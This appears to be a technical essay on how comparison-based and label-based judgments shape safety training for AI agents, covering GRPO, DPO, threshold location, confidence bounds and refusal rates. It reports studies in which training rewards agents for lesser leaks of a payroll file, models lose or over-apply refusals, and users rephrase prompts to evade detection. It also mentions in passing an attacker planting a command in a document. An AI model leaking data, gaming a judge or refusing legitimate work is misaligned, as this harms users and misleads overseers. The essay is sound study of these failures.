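Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that comparisons can reduce a complicated classification problem to finding a single number. They assume that every item has a hidden score whose sign gives the correct label. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish the scores $g$ from $g+t$, but they can sort the items, so that labels are needed only to find where the sign changes. Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, state that comparisons of this kind can at most sort the items, and that accurate labels are impossible without knowing the threshold.

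With a judge who never makes a mistake, no method can guarantee a full sort of 1,000 outcomes in fewer than 8,530 comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ orders. There are $1000!$ possible orders, and $\log_2(1000!)$ is about 8,529.4. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons.

The developer then labels the outcome in the middle of the list. If it is safe, everything on its safer side is safe too, so the line is on the other side. Each label halves the number of places where the line could be. There are 1,001 such places, counting both ends of the list, so 10 labels are enough. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that labels both ends first and needs at most $\log_2 n + 2$ labels, or about 12 here.

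| Way of judging 1,000 outcomes | Comparisons | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every outcome | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sort all outcomes together, then find the line | about 8,500 to 9,000 | 10 | about 8,500 to 9,000 |
| Sort 250 tasks with four outcomes each, then find each line | up to 1,250 | up to 750 | up to 2,000 |

Sorting saves 990 labels but adds more than 8,500 comparisons, so it is worthwhile only if a label costs at least 8.6 times as much as a comparison. The difference can be that large. In an example from Xu and colleagues, finding out a patient's exact condition requires an invasive test, but a doctor can easily say which of two patients looks healthier. For the folder task, a language model could make the comparisons and a privacy lawyer could supply the 10 labels.

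The table's last row is closer to how MOSAIC and similar methods collect comparisons, with a few rollouts per task and no comparisons between tasks. The line must therefore be found separately for each task. With four ranked outcomes, the line has five possible places, and finding it can take three labels, one fewer than labelling every outcome. The saving is large only if many outcomes share one ranking.

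Cui and Sato note that the developer doesn't need a full sort, which also orders outcomes that are on the same side of the line. But even a more efficient method must either label each outcome or connect it to a labelled outcome through a chain of comparisons. If only one of 1,000 outcomes is labelled, connecting the rest takes at least 999 comparisons. The total can't fall below 1,000 judgments, the same number needed to label every outcome.

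Kane and colleagues show that comparisons can overcome this limit if the outcomes have measurable features. Suppose two numbers describe each trajectory, such as how many people gained access to a file and how sensitive it was, and a straight line separates safe from unsafe. Their algorithm labels 30 random outcomes, uses at most 30 comparisons to find the safe one and the unsafe one closest to the line, and then uses geometry to infer the labels of many others. The number of judgments then grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. However, agent trajectories have far more than three relevant features, and with three or more, the worst case again needs about as many judgments as outcomes, unless the data meet further conditions, such as a clear gap around the boundary.

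Cui and Sato's method uses no labels. Besides the ordinary comparisons, it asks judges which of two items is harder to classify. The hardest items should lie close to the threshold, so the algorithm collects a small set of them and compares every other item with that set. In theory, a set of 35 is enough even if judges get up to 40% of the ordinary comparisons wrong. But a judge can't say which of two trajectories is closer to the line without some idea of where the line is, so the comparisons of difficulty also contain absolute information.

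### What errors do to the line

A wrong label can make the search continue in the wrong part of the list. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all 10 are right only 35% of the time. Xu and colleagues' algorithm therefore divides the sorted list into groups, labels several outcomes from a group and uses the majority label. With five labels at each of the 10 steps, all 10 majorities would be right about 92% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the search moves towards the line, where people find labelling hardest.

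Mistakes in the comparisons are harder to repair. Let $\nu'$ be the share of all pairs in which the comparison puts a safe and an unsafe outcome in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues prove that even the best possible threshold can then misclassify a share of outcomes as large as

$$\sqrt{\nu'}$$

Suppose the sort gets 800 of the 1,000 outcomes right but shuffles 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones together near the line. These form 10,000 safe–unsafe pairs, and about half of them, 5,000, are in the wrong order. That is only 1% of all 499,500 pairs, but any threshold in the shuffled region will misclassify roughly 100 outcomes, or 10%. To be sure of misclassifying no more than 1% of outcomes, the developer would need an error rate of one pair in 10,000.

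This is the worst case, and mistakes spread along the whole list would do less damage near the line. But judges are most likely to confuse outcomes that are similarly dangerous, so when they misorder a safe and an unsafe outcome, both will tend to be near the line. A judge can therefore be right about 99% of pairs and still locate the line poorly. More labels would show the developer that safe and unsafe outcomes are mixed there, but no threshold on this ranking could separate them.

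Noisy labels can also make comparisons more valuable. In one of the noise models that Xu and colleagues study, labels become less reliable near the line, so a method that uses only labels needs roughly the number required to settle a borderline case multiplied by the complexity of the classifier. If comparisons are accurate enough, using them brings the total number of judgments, counting both labels and comparisons, closer to the sum of those two quantities. If the quantities were 100 and 50, that would mean on the order of 150 judgments instead of 5,000, ignoring constant factors.

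### Trade-offs between tasks

A developer who has found the line still doesn't know how bad an outcome of one task is compared with an outcome of another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. Model B writes slightly better answers on the other two, each an improvement worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is worth far more overall.

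There is a proof that no algorithm can always choose the model a developer prefers from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for every prompt but prefer different models, because one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model. This holds for DPO, reinforcement learning and any future method that uses the same data.

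The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, so it can't distinguish a minor improvement from a vital one when nearly everyone prefers both. It would treat removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing deadly medical advice as equally large improvements. Most datasets also contain only one verdict per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

Training on comparisons can improve a model on some examples while making it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them while the average loss fell. The data contained no information about which examples could acceptably get worse.

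Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The labellers said that naming a price took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing. Training then fits the difference between two rewards to the price $w$:

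$$\big(r(y')-r(y)-w\big)^2$$

The researchers used CDPO, a version of DPO with this loss. In one experiment, labellers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the labeller preferred | 83.3% | 90.3% |
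| Favoured the better answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Favoured the better answer, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favoured the better answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favoured the better answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Won against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because it measures the choice the theorem is about. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, and CDPO was right in 92% of these. In the chatbot experiment, CDPO did no better on the average pair but did somewhat better on important ones, in exchange for worse style. The gains are small, and both chatbots lost nearly all their contests with GPT-4.

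The labellers never had to pay, and people may name prices they wouldn't actually pay. Prices also measure some harms badly. A manager might pay little to stop an agent from exposing a colleague's medical letter, although the colleague would pay a lot.

Even perfectly accurate prices wouldn't show where the safety threshold is. Somebody might pay 50 dollars to have a payroll file leak to three people instead of three hundred, and still find both leaks unacceptable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant for each prompt never changes which model is best, so their data doesn't need to determine those constants. Safe-or-unsafe labels, by contrast, would settle the medical example if the developer gave safety absolute priority, but they couldn't settle a choice between one severe leak and ten minor ones. PbCRL's heavy-tailed costs raised the same problem within a single limit.

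### A threshold inside the judge

A defender of comparisons could answer that the instructions given to real judges, like MOSAIC's, already include a standard. Letting the judge reject both outcomes would also introduce a threshold.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show mathematically how this option sets the zero point. They treat "neither" as an extra candidate with a score of zero. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of two answers, with higher scores for better ones, the probabilities are

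$$P(A)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{1+e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}},\qquad P(\text{neither})=\frac{1}{1+e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the judge picks A 58% of the time, B 21% and neither 21%. If both scores drop by 3, the judge picks A 11% of the time, B 4% and neither 84%. When the judge does pick an answer, it still picks A 73% of the time, as it would in an ordinary comparison, but the larger share of "neither" verdicts shows that both answers are much worse. With the "neither" option, a score above zero means that the judge is more likely to accept an answer than reject it.

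These verdicts are labels in another form. When Rho and Lee test their model, they count a "neither" verdict as an "unacceptable" label for each answer, and a choice of A as an "acceptable" label for A. The zero point also depends on the prompt, because people accept more flaws in a poem than in a medical answer. Two outcomes that score 1 on different tasks therefore pass their own standards by the same margin, but they may not be equally dangerous.

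In tests on the sentiment of film reviews, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers as taking a single one. Returning the best answer only if it scored above a calibrated threshold, and nothing otherwise, cut these failures by 70%. An agent could use the same check to hand a task back to its user when every plan looks unsafe.

Developers often discard judgments that neither option is acceptable. Rho and Lee report that the makers of HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons, offered the label "Neither response is valid" and then removed those examples. Seneviratne and colleagues also removed pairs of robot paths that annotators had rejected.

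Balancing the data can also move the threshold. Suppose judges reject both answers in 10% of cases, and a developer who wants to train the model on more unsafe examples repeats those cases until they make up half of the training set. By Rho and Lee's formula, every learned score falls by about 2.2. An answer that should score 1.5 would get −0.7, and the system would reject it. The repetition would make the system overcautious even though the judges' verdicts stayed the same.

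*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole chatbots. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both answers are bad, and the paper's model includes an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero. A real chatbot's score then reflects its absolute quality on a prompt as well as its rank, as long as voters keep using "bad" to mean the same thing.

Comparisons don't locate the line, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of fixed chatbot versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%, so the voters' threshold for a bad answer moved. Yet in 2024, when voters chose between the two answers, they picked the stronger chatbot as often at the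 end as at the beginning.

Changes in who voted don't explain the rise. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. The prompts differed, but the trend remained after the researchers accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. People may have come to expect more as chatbots improved, or they may have noticed more mistakes, but there is no way to tell which from the votes.

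Safety standards could drift in the same way, though the study measured general quality. The zero point would then differ between "acceptable" labels from 2023 and those from 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of old items in every round of judging. When they estimated the monthly change from other chatbots' votes and subtracted it, the average trend for a chatbot fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could include the same fifty trajectories in each round of safety judgments and correct for any change in the verdicts. If a language model is the judge, the standard won't become stricter while the same model is used, but it might when the model is replaced.

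### What a guarantee requires

A developer who promises that harm will stay below some limit needs the line to be in the right place, and also needs to know how far chance could have influenced the test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues deal with chance. Their method, HC-RLHF, calculates its upper bound on a model's average cost from $m$ held-out prompts:

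$$U=\bar{C}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the model's answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those costs, and $t$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence with a large sample. The algorithm returns the model only if $U$ is zero or less. With 400 prompts, an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4, $U$ is −0.17, so the model passes. An unsafe model can pass only if $U$ falls below the model's true average cost, which happens at most 5% of the time.

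The cost in this guarantee is the cost model's output, not the harm an answer would do. Safe RLHF tied that output to safety labels through its hypothetical boundary answer. Chittepu and colleagues left out the label terms, which they describe as artificially inflating and deflating costs, and trained their cost model on comparisons alone, so its training data does not determine where zero should be. Adding 1 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but the bound in the example would be 0.83 and the algorithm would return "No Solution Found" for the same chatbot.

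The HC-RLHF experiments share this limitation. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This is just enough to support the claim, because a method that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of passing all 30 trials. But the learned cost also determined which models counted as unsafe. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46 times and less harmless 29 times. This suggests that the method improves safety, but it doesn't show that its answers are safe.

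A guarantee based on comparisons can be sound if it promises only improvement. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) offers performance guarantees from human preferences without access to the true reward. A hospital could use such a method to avoid replacing its agent with a worse one. But if the old agent leaked records every day, a new one that leaked them every week could still be a proven improvement.

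To put an upper limit on the rate of harm itself, the developer has to test the finished system on new tasks and have somebody label whether each outcome is a violation. A system with a 1% violation rate would produce no violations in 300 independent trials with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so a test with that result supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. One violation would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a violation. The system's training doesn't affect this calculation, so a developer could train with comparisons alone and use labels only for the test.

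The trials must be independent. Three hundred attempts at the same ten tasks provide little evidence about how a system would handle an eleventh. Repeating the test on many systems is also risky. If a developer tested 20 systems, each with a violation rate of 1%, on fresh sets of 300 tasks, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had no violations. Reporting only that system's result would be misleading. The labels must also be accurate. If a judge misses half of all violations, an apparent upper limit of 1% on the violation rate should be 2%.

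The result also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues make the same assumption about their prompts, and warn that prompts can change as users rephrase requests to avoid detection. If the 300 tasks were ordinary requests to tidy folders, we could not use them to estimate an upper limit on how often the agent leaks a file when an attacker has planted a command in one of the documents.

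## What a purely relative reward does to behaviour

Suppose an agent attempts the folder task four times and exposes the payroll file every time: to three people, the team, the whole company, and anyone with the link. If the judge ranks the attempts from best to worst in that order, MOSAIC sums each attempt's wins and gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the two smaller leaks more likely. Four harmless attempts with an equally clear ranking would get the same advantages, and training would make the two ranked lowest less likely.

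### Why the average is always 1.5

Every comparison gives out exactly one point, which the winner takes or both rollouts share. Four rollouts need six comparisons, so they always divide six points among them, or 1.5 each on average. With $n$ rollouts, the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}=\frac{n-1}{2}$$

This formula does not depend on how dangerous the rollouts are. GRPO measures each rollout against its group's average, so the group's advantages always add up to zero. Unless all the rollouts earn the same points, at least one scores above average, and the judge's part of the reward makes that rollout more likely even if it did serious harm.

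A developer also can't tell from the average reward whether training is working, because it is 1.5 at both the first step and the last. Agarwal and colleagues measured consistency as the share of comparisons that were ties, which rose from about half to about three quarters by step 50 of 80. They point out that a model whose attempts were all equally inappropriate would score just as high on this measure.

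Ties also affect whether training encourages an unsafe attempt. Suppose one of the four attempts is safe and the other three leak the file. If the judge ranks all four, the points are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the mildest leak still gets an advantage of +0.45, so training encourages it. If the judge calls the three leaks equal, the safe attempt earns 3 points and each leak earns 1. The advantages are then +1.73 for the safe attempt and −0.58 for each leak, exactly what safe-or-unsafe labels would produce.

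### A floor under the average

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to GRPO with graded rewards in general. They trained Qwen3-8B to check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model rated two solutions, one correct and one wrong, and earned 1 or 0.5 for favouring the correct one and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one group, the average reward was −1.125, so an attempt that favoured the wrong solution and earned −1 got an advantage of +0.125, before any division by the standard deviation. In an early training batch, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

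Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b=\max(R_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r)),\qquad A_i=r_i-b$$

With $R_{\min}$ at 0, the attempt above gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group average rises above $R_{\min}$, the usual formula applies and correct attempts are scored against each other. About 30% of the samples used the group average early in training, rising later to 80%.

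The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | GRPO with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The floor lowered scores by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem the model had trained on. It raised them by 1.5 points in one of the transfer tests and by almost nothing in the other. These differences are small, although Garg and colleagues emphasise the transfer results, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO clearly learned a lot even though some failures were rewarded. The experiments also concern correctness, so they don't show how much damage the same mechanism would do in safety training.

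A floor can't fix the problem with summed wins, because a harmless group and a harmful one get the same points. A floor of 1.5 would change nothing, and a floor of 2 would still give the best of four leaks a positive advantage. A floor only works if scores have a fixed meaning, and comparisons don't determine where zero falls. A developer could combine the two kinds of judgment by using comparisons to rank the rollouts and giving no positive advantage to any rollout that a pointwise judge labels unsafe.

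### How selection can climb out of the harmful region

Defenders of comparisons can accept all this and still expect the agent to become safe. Each new group of attempts comes from the updated model, so an attempt that won earlier in training is later compared with better ones. On this view, encouraging a leak to the team is a mistake only if training stops there.

As a simple model, suppose each round of training has the same effect as sampling two attempts and keeping the safer one. At the start, only 1% of the agent's attempts are safe, and the rest leak the file.

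| Outcome | Start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to the company | 60% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Leak to the team | 30% | 53% | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Leak to three people | 9% | 30% | 67% | 52% | 8% |
| No leak | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

Leaks to the team and leaks to three people both become more common before they disappear. The share of safe attempts after $k$ rounds is $1-0.99^{2^k}$, which approaches 100%. The judge doesn't need a threshold between safe and unsafe, as long as it ranks no leak above a small one.

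The reply depends on the agent sometimes making safe attempts. If the agent starts with a 0% chance of a safe attempt, the formula gives 0% after any number of rounds, and the agent settles on leaks to three people. A very small chance can have the same result in practice. The MOSAIC run with the rising share of ties had 80 steps of 16 rollouts, or 1,280 in total. If the agent behaved safely once in 10,000 attempts, the whole run would have only a 12% chance of including at least one safe rollout. MOSAIC's models were much more likely to act safely from the start, since they had a refusal tool and refused most harmful tasks before training.

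The judge must also be able to tell the outcomes apart. If it can't distinguish a leak to three people from no leak, both become more common but keep their original ratio of 9 to 1, so the agent ends up leaking the file in 90% of its attempts. This could easily happen if the harm isn't visible in the trajectory, for example because the agent shares a folder with a group without listing the group's members.

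Ties can prevent training from rewarding a lesser harm, but they can't make an agent safe by themselves. *LCO* (2026) allows ties by having a judge choose the safer and more robust of two agent trajectories, or answer "None" if there is no significant difference. If a judge calls four leaks equal, the comparisons give none of them a positive advantage, but the agent doesn't learn to avoid leaking either.

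### When every attempt is unsafe

Groups of answers with no safe attempt can be common in safety training. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with safe-or-unsafe rewards. In half of the groups of eight, every answer was unsafe, so the group gave no training signal. On the hardest prompts, the models kept giving unsafe answers, which became more varied.

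They attribute the variety to a bonus for diverse output, which developers often add to GRPO so that the model keeps exploring. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the effect of this bonus. If all the answers the model can reach are equally unsafe, only these two terms remain, and the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

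where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_H$ the strength of the bonus. If the two are equally strong, $\alpha$ is 0.5. An agent that leaked files by email 80% of the time and through a shared link 20% of the time would move to 67% and 33%. It would be no safer, and a filter that blocked only leaks by email would catch fewer of them.

Beacon gives the model a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt and, alongside GRPO, trains it to imitate that answer. On Qwen3-8B, the average error across three tests of harmfulness and one of over-refusal was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after ordinary GRPO and 1.9% after Beacon. Three other methods, which address the missing signal without safe examples, did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO, at 16.1% to 16.5%. Examples of safe behaviour seem to have helped more than a stronger signal about the model's own attempts.

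When Chen and colleagues added the reference answers to a partial version of Beacon, the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%, but over-refusal also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%. The full version reduced over-refusal to 1.2% by rewarding usefulness on harmless prompts and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those prompts. Beacon requires someone to supply answers already known to be safe, and the harmful prompts must be identified in advance.

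### How DPO can lower the probability of both answers

DPO can also go wrong by making both answers in a pair less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between them. Suppose a model gives each of two refusals a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred refusal is now five times as likely as the other, so the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.62 with a $\beta$ of 0.1. But the combined probability of the two refusals has fallen from 20% to 6%, and the other 14 percentage points have moved to answers that the judge never evaluated.

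Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small models to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training on one pair raises a word's score according to how well its numbers line up with the difference between the preferred and the rejected word. Take an invented case with two numbers per word, one for agreement and one for plainness:

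| Word | Agreement | Plainness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | +4 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Multiplying each word's numbers by these and adding the results gives the last column. "Never" is the stronger disagreement, so moving away from it also means moving towards agreement. "Yes" gains the most, and because probabilities must add to one, "No" becomes less likely even though its score hasn't changed.

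### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues then produced the first clear case in safety training. They took two chatbots with some existing safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the chatbots already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

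DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more, but Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on unseen prompts were similar. The training made no attempt to preserve usefulness, so a trade-off with usefulness can't explain the drop. Choosing the winner at random when both answers were of the same kind gave similar results, so a poor choice of winner wasn't the cause either.

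A pair of refusals contains almost no information about safety, but DPO still has to push the two answers apart. To find the pairs that do the most damage, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal representations over all positions in each answer, giving $h^+$ for the preferred answer and $h^-$ for the rejected one. They then compute

$$\text{CHES}=h^+\cdot h^- - \lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers as more similar. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again above that. Adding a term that makes the model imitate the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less than filtering did.

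Later work tries to avoid discarding so much of the data, at least 85%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep pairs that the model can't easily distinguish but don't apply the DPO loss to them. Instead, they make small random changes to the model and check whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. These checks determine the direction of the update, so a change that makes both answers less likely doesn't count as progress.

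Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, instead add a term that pulls each answer's probability back towards the reference model's. The strength of the pull is

$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)-\frac12$$

If the preferred answer's probability halves, this value is −0.17, and training pushes the probability back up in proportion. In tests on eight model families, DPO and SafeDPO made the models much less harmful but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Suan made them nearly as safe as DPO did, with fewer of these refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the probability of the preferred answers in one of the models fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO.

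Displacement can therefore make models refuse too little, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, or too much, as in Cherednichenko and Klypa's. One likely reason for the difference is the data. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa used a public safety dataset to train models that had no earlier safety training. In both cases, the comparisons didn't determine which answers gained the lost probability.

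GRPO can also cause displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that it can lower the probability of correct answers or barely raise it. For agents that use tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that the effect gets worse when the wrong attempts resemble the right ones. But unlike DPO on fixed pairs, GRPO keeps sampling new attempts, so a judge can mark down harmful answers once they start to appear. Displacement may also help explain why whole-trajectory DPO produced no safe successes in Lee and colleagues' household robot, whose safe and unsafe trajectories contained many of the same actions.

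### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Razin and colleagues measured only refusals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents that mostly get legitimate requests but can carry them out dangerously. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how large. Qwen 2.5 7B raised the dose to a guessed 1,500 mg twice a day. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

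The task comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another separately scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. To make training pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired those of the 3,888 resulting trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs. Some were trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for both in sequence, and some for the average of the two scores. The tests used tasks that were not in the training data and a different scoring model.

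The table averages Plaut's scores over the four models and both scoring models, with $\beta$ at 0.05.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness:

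$$\frac{\text{safety after both}-\text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only}-\text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

With the averages in the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or 84%. When the order was reversed, only about 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived. The 84% is encouraging because earlier studies of chatbots had found that further training easily erodes safety.

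However, the persistence may partly reflect helpfulness training that was too weak to undo much. On its own, that training left average helpfulness almost unchanged. Plaut is sceptical that a general failure of the helpfulness training explains the persistence, but hasn't ruled it out.

Plaut also found a linear trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Across all training configurations, the change in one accounted for 77% of the variation in the change in the other ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both at once only led to another point on the line, even though the training data included trajectories that did well on both, such as those in which the agent looked up missing information before acting.

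The way Plaut selected the pairs may explain why the models didn't learn this. In Plaut's table of typical scores, a careful success gets 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 3. A complete refusal gets 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, and a reckless success gets 0 or 1 and 3, an average of 1.5 to 2. A careful success therefore beats either one by at most 1.5 points, but a pair needed a gap of 2. So the joint training data would rarely, if ever, have shown a careful success beating a refusal or a reckless success. Plaut also notes that joint training used far fewer pairs, between 2,000 and 3,600, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal. The line may therefore be a product of this dataset and not a limit on what comparisons can teach.

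### Choosing an intended balance

If a developer does face such a line, comparisons along one dimension show only which way to move. A safety comparison favours the safer trajectory whether the agent is reckless or already refuses half of its harmless tasks. The agent's final position on that line depends on the choice of pairs, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. To reach a chosen balance, the developer has to measure the two kinds of error separately and adjust the training until both are acceptable.

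MOSAIC's judge considers both kinds of error, but the direction of the change still depended on the model, and repeated runs show that the end point also varies by chance. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings:

| Run | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 2 | 94% | 31% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% |
| 4 | 77% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 19% |
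| 6 | 90% | 24% |

Refusal rates varied more across these runs than across the three different models, which refused 15% to 23% of harmless tasks after training. Those models may therefore have ended up so close together partly by luck. The larger Qwen3-30B ended outside that range, as its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 34% to 39%. Nobody repeated the pointwise training, so absolute labels might have produced just as much variation.

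Only the first run would have satisfied a developer who wanted the agent to refuse at least 85% of harmful tasks and no more than 15% of harmless ones. The judge's average reward was 1.5 in all six runs, so telling them apart required AgentHarm.
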